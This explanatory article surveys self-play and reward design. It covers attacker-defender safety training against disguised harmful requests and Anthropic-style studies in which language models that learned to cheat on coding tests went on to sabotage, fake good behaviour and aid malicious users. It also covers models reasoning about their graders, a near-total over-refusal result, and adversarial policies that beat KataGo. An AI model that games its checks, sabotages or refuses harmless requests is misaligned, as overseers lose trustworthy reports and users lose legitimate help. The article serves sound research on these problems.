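*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it unknowingly. The defender wins by guessing the word and loses if it guesses wrong. The game is a draw if neither has won when the turns run out. The attacker's total reward is always the negative of the defender's.

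Two models first imitated games played by GPT-4, then trained on games against copies of themselves. One of them, LLaMA-2-7B, raised its average score on a set of general and reasoning tests from 49.2 to 52.6. About a third of that gain came from the imitation stage. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether the models also learned to cheat or bluff.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The reward, given only at the end of each game, was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One network played both sides. The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. A model that had already trained heavily on reasoning gained much less from self-play, rising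 from 60.4% to 61.8%.

Training against a fixed opponent worked less well. The model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. Game agents also learn to beat one style of play when that is all they meet.

One failure in this study came from the learning method. When Liu, Yu and colleagues estimated advantages without a separate average reward for each game and role, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The games and the reward were the same as in the successful runs, but a developer who saw only the collapse might easily have blamed the reward.

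Language models can also exploit flaws in a game's software. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models two-player games deliberately built so that a player could read a file containing its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent would see. It reports that the rate of cheating varied greatly between models and between games. Telling a model that its opponent was weak or strong made little difference. The results show that such exploits can occur in competitive games, but not that self-play causes them, because the models weren't trained on these games.

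### Attackers and defenders in safety training

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for wording that gets round the refusals. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a game in which one model plays both sides. The attacker rewrites a request it is given, aiming to make a harmful one harder to recognise or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender answers, and a separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

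| What the judge finds | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is harmless | $+r_{\text{harm}}$ | $-r_{\text{harm}}$ |
| The answer is harmful | $-r_{\text{harm}}$ | $+r_{\text{harm}}$ |
| The defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one | $+r_{\text{refusal}}$ | $-r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| The defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one | $-r_{\text{refusal}}$ | $+r_{\text{refusal}}$ |

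Each exchange earns one reward for harm and one for refusal. The model also gets a small reward in either role for using the required format, and the attacker gets one for not changing whether a request is harmful.

Training includes harmless requests because otherwise the defender could earn full reward by refusing everything. That would be specification gaming again, and it would make the model useless. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' comparison, another safety method, LLM-LAT, made Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly harmless, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered on one test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. After self-play training instead, the model answered 94.8%.

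The attacker also took a shortcut when it trained against a fixed defender. It increasingly changed the nature of the request it was supposed to disguise, and it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The table below gives some of the results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions also practised ordinary conversation.

| | Before training | Trained only as defender | Trained by self-play |
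|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised requests (WildGuardTest) | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Answers to harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play reduced harmful answers the most but slightly increased unnecessary refusals. On a set of well-known jailbreak prompts, though, it led to harmful answers about as often as defender-only training did (10.6% versus 10.4%). The improvements also held when judges not used in training scored the answers, so the defender hadn't just learned to exploit its own judge.

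Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of an idealised zero-sum version of this game, the defender's answer to any request is safe. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it assumes that a refusal never earns a negative reward. In the rewards they used, refusing a harmless request earns $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ before the format reward is added. This is negative if the penalty for a wrong refusal, $r_{\text{refusal}}$, is larger than $r_{\text{harm}}$. "Safe" here also means only that the judge rates the answer safe. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the game leaves that harm out, just as a zero-sum combat game can leave out the bystanders.

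### Does cheating on one task spread to others?

A boat that learns to circle in a lagoon does not also learn to lie, but in language models, learning to cheat has sometimes led to much worse behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported this in a November 2025 study that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes at length. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own production training where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code.

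Anthropic found three remedies that worked. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was to vary the safety training, since safety training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in chat but not when it carried out tasks on its own. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct largely disappeared.

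Jose and Stastny (2026) got similar results in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misconduct scores rose as the cheating began. With inoculation prompts, the scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

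The model was also trained beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents meant to teach it that this kind of cheating is acceptable. Its answers seemed to reflect this view, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never been trained on the documents.

Other experiments in 2026 found that cheating led to less misconduct of other kinds. The UK AI Security Institute's replication, *some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, used two families of open models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models learned to cheat consistently, but wider misconduct appeared in only some of the runs. The open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b also learned to cheat on a varied set of programming tasks, this time without being told beforehand how to do it. They also cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no sabotage, faked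 good behaviour or other serious misconduct.

The models, the tasks and the advance information all differed between these studies, so the results don't contradict each other. The lack of advance information may explain why the last two models behaved better, or their training may have been too short or too narrow for the cheating to spread. Comparing the studies can't show which difference mattered. It is fairly clear that language models learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded, and that this can lead to worse conduct, but how often it does so in ordinary training is much less certain.

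*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks.

### How far the comparison goes

In both kinds of system, training strengthens whatever earns reward, including shortcuts. A model that ends a program before the tests run is exploiting a shortcut, and so is a defender that avoids risk by refusing everything. Varied opponents help in both cases, and so does a measure of success that wasn't used in training.

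Language models can learn the wrong goal, too. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes what it calls reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader rewards and acts on that inference. Getting a high score from the grader and doing the task usually look the same during training, much like reaching the wall and reaching the coin in CoinRun, but they differ when the grader makes a mistake.

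A small game agent such as a Unity striker observes distances and directions but not its reward script, so it can't reason about a grader. Large models can reason about how people evaluate them, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that their reward hacking therefore differs in kind from the isolated bugs of earlier reinforcement learning. OpenAI notes that versions of several leading models reason explicitly during training about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

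Language models also start with associations from the text they were trained on, which probably explains why inoculation prompting works. The reward and the cheating stay the same, but the prompt changes what the cheating implies about how the model should behave elsewhere. A Unity network that starts with random weights and receives no language has no concept of cheating, so we have no similar reason to expect that a goalkeeper that exploits a physics bug will become worse in other ways.

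Bad behaviour can spread between language models without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. A trained striker normally can't pick up a trick by watching a teammate use it once, because its network stops changing when training ends. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent copied its partner, but only because training had rewarded it for doing so.

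Joint passivity is the one failure with no clear counterpart in these language-model studies. Most of their competitive rewards were zero-sum or nearly so, which removes the chance for both sides to gain, and none of the studies penalized agents for engaging. If they had penalized every message, two language models might well have learned to stop talking.

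## Does a rising rating mean that the agents play well?

A rising rating does not necessarily mean that the agents play well. During self-play, ML-Agents plots each policy's cumulative reward and Elo rating, and either curve can rise without the agents becoming harder to beat. A developer who uses these curves to choose between two reward functions can easily pick the worse one.

### What the curves leave out

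Unity warns that cumulative reward isn't a reliable measure of skill, because it depends on the opponent. A striker's reward can rise just because the goalkeeper can no longer stop a shot it used to stop.

Totals from two reward functions aren't comparable either, because they are in different units. Suppose one group of strikers gets 1 for a goal and nothing else, while another also gets 0.1 for each shot. The first group scores in 60% of episodes, for an average reward of 0.6. The second scores in only 40% but takes five shots per episode, so it averages 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, a higher reward for fewer goals.

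Elo avoids this problem as long as the toolkit records the results correctly. But *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that a rating measures skill relative to a given pool of players. By default, each ML-Agents run starts its ratings at 1200 and rates its policies only against others from the same run. If one run ends at 1500 and another at 1400, the second run's agents might still beat the first's.

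Adding 100 points to every rating in a pool changes none of the predicted results. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) therefore fixed the scale by giving a rating of zero to a program that plays perfectly on small boards. Unity games have no perfect player, but a scripted opponent that plays against the agents from every run can fix the scale instead, though only roughly if the game has many cycles.

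### How a rating can rise in a circle

Suppose that, among three tennis policies, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so all three have the same rating. Elo then predicts an even match for every pairing, even though each policy has an opponent that usually beats it.

A 70% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of $400 \log_{10}(0.7/0.3) \approx 147$ points. Elo can describe the results exactly only if the gaps around every loop of players add up to zero, a condition that *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proves in general form. The gaps here add up to 441 points.

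Suppose a single learner starts by playing like A, changes to C, then to B, and then back to A. Each version beats the one before it 70% of the time. If the learner's rating came only from games against its previous version, the rating would climb by 147 points at each change. After three changes the rating would be 441 points higher, but the learner would play exactly as it did at the start.

The pool of snapshots in ML-Agents makes this less likely, but only while the pool contains the older styles. In Unity's settings for Strikers Vs. Goalie, the pool covers 500,000 steps, so a cycle that takes longer could go unnoticed. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), AlphaStar's developers tried to avoid cycles by having agents play against all previous players in their pool.

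Elo ratings can also mispredict results when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Under Elo, the first two results imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time. A single rating per player can't fit all three results, and the errors can grow quickly when the pool contains near-copies of the same agent, as successive snapshots from one training run often are.

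### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy can be pictured as a spinning top. The height is playing strength, and the width at each height is the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because very weak players lose to nearly everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles beat some rivals and lose to others. It narrows again at high strengths, where results depend mostly on skill and few cycles remain.

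"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that if two players can exchange $n$ bits of information through their moves before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of at least $2^n$ strategies. In the strategies the proof constructs, players use their opening moves to reveal which strategy they are following, then play out a prearranged result. Go therefore has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play like that, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into such long cycles.

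The experiments are closer to practice. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents for each game, mostly search programs of different strengths, including some set up to lose. All the real games they studied had the spinning-top shape, while some games invented for theoretical work did not. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games people played on two chess sites.

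Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated a learner that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of its pool with a new strategy that beat the pool on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest strategy that qualified. With a small pool, the learner cycled among strategies in every real game, but above a critical pool size it reached the best strategies in almost all of them.

A pool of ten snapshots in ML-Agents may contain only one or two styles, because all ten come from the same policy at slightly different stages of training. Agents trained for a few million steps are also more likely to be in the wide middle than near the tip. Both points suggest that cycles deserve more attention in a Unity project than in a contest between experts, though nobody seems to have measured the shape of a Unity game.

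### Opponents that win without playing well

An average over many opponents can hide one that wins nearly every time. Exploitability measures this worst case. In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v,$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the expected return of a challenger $\pi'$ and $v$ is what the challenger's side would get at equilibrium. In the penalty-kick example, the striker scores half the time at equilibrium. Against a goalkeeper that dives left on 90% of kicks, a striker that always shoots right scores 90% of the time, so the goalkeeper's exploitability is 0.4 goals per kick.

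In a larger game, nobody can compute the best challenger, but a developer can freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. If that opponent scores on 75% of kicks, the exploitability is at least 0.25, and higher if a better challenger exists.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against the simulated humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. The new opponents learned with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and got a reward only at the end of each game. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, and the new one won 86%. The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

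Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner lost only because it hadn't seen a blocker on the ground before. A blocker that moved at random and another that did nothing each won less than 1% of games, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone wasn't the cause. Hiding the blocker's position from the runner made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which then won 78% of games, but the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

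The method didn't work everywhere. A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversaries learned to kneel in a stable position. They did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three humanoid victims. They were also much less successful against the ants, whose bodies have fewer joints for an opponent to observe.

More training against the adversary helped the runner only against that adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss. In either case, Gleave and colleagues could train a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. The new adversaries had to trip the runner up physically, which suggests that the extra training had removed the original weakness.

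### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoids weren't especially skilled, so better agents might not have had the same weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

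The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It usually wins by leading KataGo to misjudge a large group of stones that forms a ring. Human experts learned to use this strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

Wang and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the spinning top, which implies that cycles should be rare among very strong players. The two results may be compatible, because Czarnecki and colleagues' board-game agents were search programs with different settings. None had trained to beat one particular opponent, so the sample could easily have missed strategies like this one. The spinning top may describe games between ordinary players well even if strong players are still vulnerable to an opponent trained specifically to beat them.

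Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had added examples of the losing positions to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to learn. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

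| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences remained beatable, but the first two helped. Against the December 2023 version, the adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary. The adversary behind the 81% figure almost stopped winning when the program searched eight times as many positions. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.

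KataGo's extra training stopped the original adversary completely, and in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. But the defences didn't carry over well to new variations of the attacks, even when the differences looked minor to a human player.

These networks date from May 2024 or earlier, and the more recent evidence is anecdotal. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news story, quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying in an August livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool. He said the method was discovered using weak programs built to beat strong ones. His account fits the earlier research, but it isn't a test of any current program.

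A loss to a human isn't always a sign of this weakness. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start and apparently played normally. To identify exploits, Wang and colleagues look for a loop in which the winner loses to somebody the loser can beat, but Shin would beat almost anyone.

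Similar problems exist outside Go and wrestling. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained agents in StarCraft II and simulated driving did far worse around other agents that had learned to disrupt them without taking part in the contest.

### Is the reward to blame?

The reward in Go is hard to fault, because winning is exactly what the developers want and the game is zero-sum. A policy that maximised its chance of winning against every opponent would have no such weakness. But training maximises reward only against the opponents the agent meets. If none of them plays a certain way, the agent can't learn from the reward how to deal with it, however well the developer designed that reward.

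Limited training is a better explanation, at least in theory. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium, where no challenger can gain anything. More practice also seems to help in a small game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, then trained new challengers against frozen copies of Solly from different stages. The challengers easily beat a copy trained for 10,000 steps but struggled more and more against later ones. However, each challenger was a small network trained for a million steps, so they may have missed weaknesses that stronger challengers would find.

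The Go program KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one powerful graphics processor, and it still misjudged positions that an amateur can learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that always plays a copy of itself has little reason to explore positions that both copies misjudge. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the usual network design as the sole cause, but not deep learning in general.

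If self-play is the problem, more varied opponents should help. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach that draws opponents from the whole history of training but favours those that are hard to beat. ML-Agents, by contrast, gives every stored snapshot the same chance of being chosen.

*Reinforcement Learning* measured the benefit of variety in the fighting game Street Fighter by training PPO challengers against frozen policies, with three random seeds. It compared a policy trained by ordinary single-player PPO with policies from several two-player methods. Two of these methods, league training and PSRO (policy-space response oracles), build a pool of opponents that target each other's weaknesses. The single-player policy was easier to exploit than almost all the two-player policies, but challengers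 could exploit those policies too.

The opponents in training therefore seem to matter more than the reward. This conclusion is tentative because none of these studies changed the reward and then measured exploitability. A shaping reward that pushes every agent toward one style could make agents easier to exploit by narrowing the range of opponents they train against. A bonus for unusual tactics might widen that range.

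### A fair test of two rewards

To compare how well two rewards train strikers and goalkeepers, a developer should use the same pitch, physics, observations, networks, training settings and number of training steps for each side under both rewards. If the developer tunes the settings for one reward, the other should get the same amount of tuning. Testing the agents at two or more points in training also helps, because the benefit of shaping can shrink with time, as it did in Generals.io.

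Each reward needs several complete training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and other chance events. Five runs for each of two rewards produce ten sets of strikers and ten goalkeepers. The developer should decide in advance which snapshot from each run to test, such as the last one, because picking the best-looking one favours lucky runs.

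Every set of strikers then plays every goalkeeper, including those trained with the other reward. Wang and Soatto ran a similar tournament in MiniHedgemony, and *ARAC* (2025) presents a grid of win rates between policies from different stages of self-play. The numbers below are invented and show the percentage of games the strikers win.

| | Goalkeepers trained with X | Goalkeepers trained with Y |
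|---|---|---|
| Strikers trained with X | 50% | 35% |
| Strikers trained with Y | 60% | 45% |

The Y strikers are better than the X strikers, winning 10 percentage points more against either group of goalkeepers. They still win less in their own run (45%) than the X strikers do in theirs (50%), because the Y goalkeepers are also better, conceding 15 percentage points less than the X goalkeepers to either group of strikers.

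The ten matches between strikers and goalkeepers from the same run should be scored separately, because those agents have practised against each other and their results may reflect familiarity as well as skill.

A script should record each result from events in the game, such as the ball crossing the line, not from the reward or the toolkit's Elo rating. It should use the same rule for both rewards.

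All of these opponents come from self-play, so they may share the same blind spots. The developer should add some that played no part in training:

- A goalkeeper that doesn't move, one that moves at random and one that follows the ball
- Scripted strikers that always shoot early, or always dribble first
- Policies from separate runs with a third reward or different settings
- Human players, if the game is meant for them

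Very simple opponents are worth including in the tests. In Gleave and colleagues' penalty shootout, opponents that moved at random or not at all won 30% to 50% of games.

The last opponent is a newly trained challenger. To test a goalkeeper, the developer freezes it and trains new strikers against it from scratch, rewarding them only for the result. Every goalkeeper should face the same number of challengers, each given the same amount of training, and the most successful challenger gives the best lower bound on exploitability. The developer can compare the challengers' win rates directly because the equilibrium value $v$, though unknown, is a property of the game and so is the same for every goalkeeper.

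If no challenger succeeds, the goalkeeper may be strong or the challengers may be weak. A simple check is to train challengers the same way against a goalkeeper with an obvious flaw, such as always diving left, and see whether they can beat it. Gleave and colleagues trained one adversary in about eight hours on four processor cores. At that speed, training three challengers for each of ten goalkeepers would take ten days on one four-core machine, though a Unity game could be faster or slower.

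Win rates don't describe how the agents play, so the developer can also record the share of games that time out, the goalkeeper's average distance from its goal, and the number of shots per minute. Neither reward function should include these measures. If a reward function gives a bonus for shots, a higher shot count shows that the strikers learned to collect the bonus but doesn't show that they attack better.

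### How many games and how many runs?

If an agent wins a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent games, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near a 50% win rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 2.5 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many games. The standard error of the difference between two agents' win rates is about 1.4 times as large, or 3.5 points after 400 games each. A 5-point lead is then only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck.

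These figures describe how well the developer knows one pair of trained agents. They don't show what the reward would produce if training started again with another seed. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $k$ runs and $n$ games for each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}.$$

More games shrink only the second term. With $\sigma$ at 10 percentage points and win rates near 50%, the errors are:

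| Training runs | Games per run | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.5 points |

Differences between training runs can be larger than the error from playing a limited number of games. Gleave and colleagues tested three humanoid sumo victims trained by the same method with different seeds. The adversaries trained against them won 88%, 62% and 45% of 1,000 games each. The standard error from the games alone is at most 1.6 points per victim. The average win rate is 65%, and its standard error based on the spread between victims is about 12.5 points, which more games would barely reduce. Each victim faced its own adversary, so some of the spread may come from luck in training the adversaries.

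Three runs per reward are rarely enough to compare two rewards. Suppose all three Y runs do better than all three X runs. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to two rewards, three runs each, and in two of them the three best runs all have the same reward. If the reward made no difference, one reward would therefore still beat the other in every run 10% of the time. With five runs per reward, there are 252 ways, and the probability drops to 0.8%.

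A developer with limited computing power should therefore reduce the number of test games before reducing the number of training runs. In the tournament with ten sets of strikers and ten goalkeepers, with 100 games per pairing, each set of strikers still plays 900 games against goalkeepers from other runs, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.
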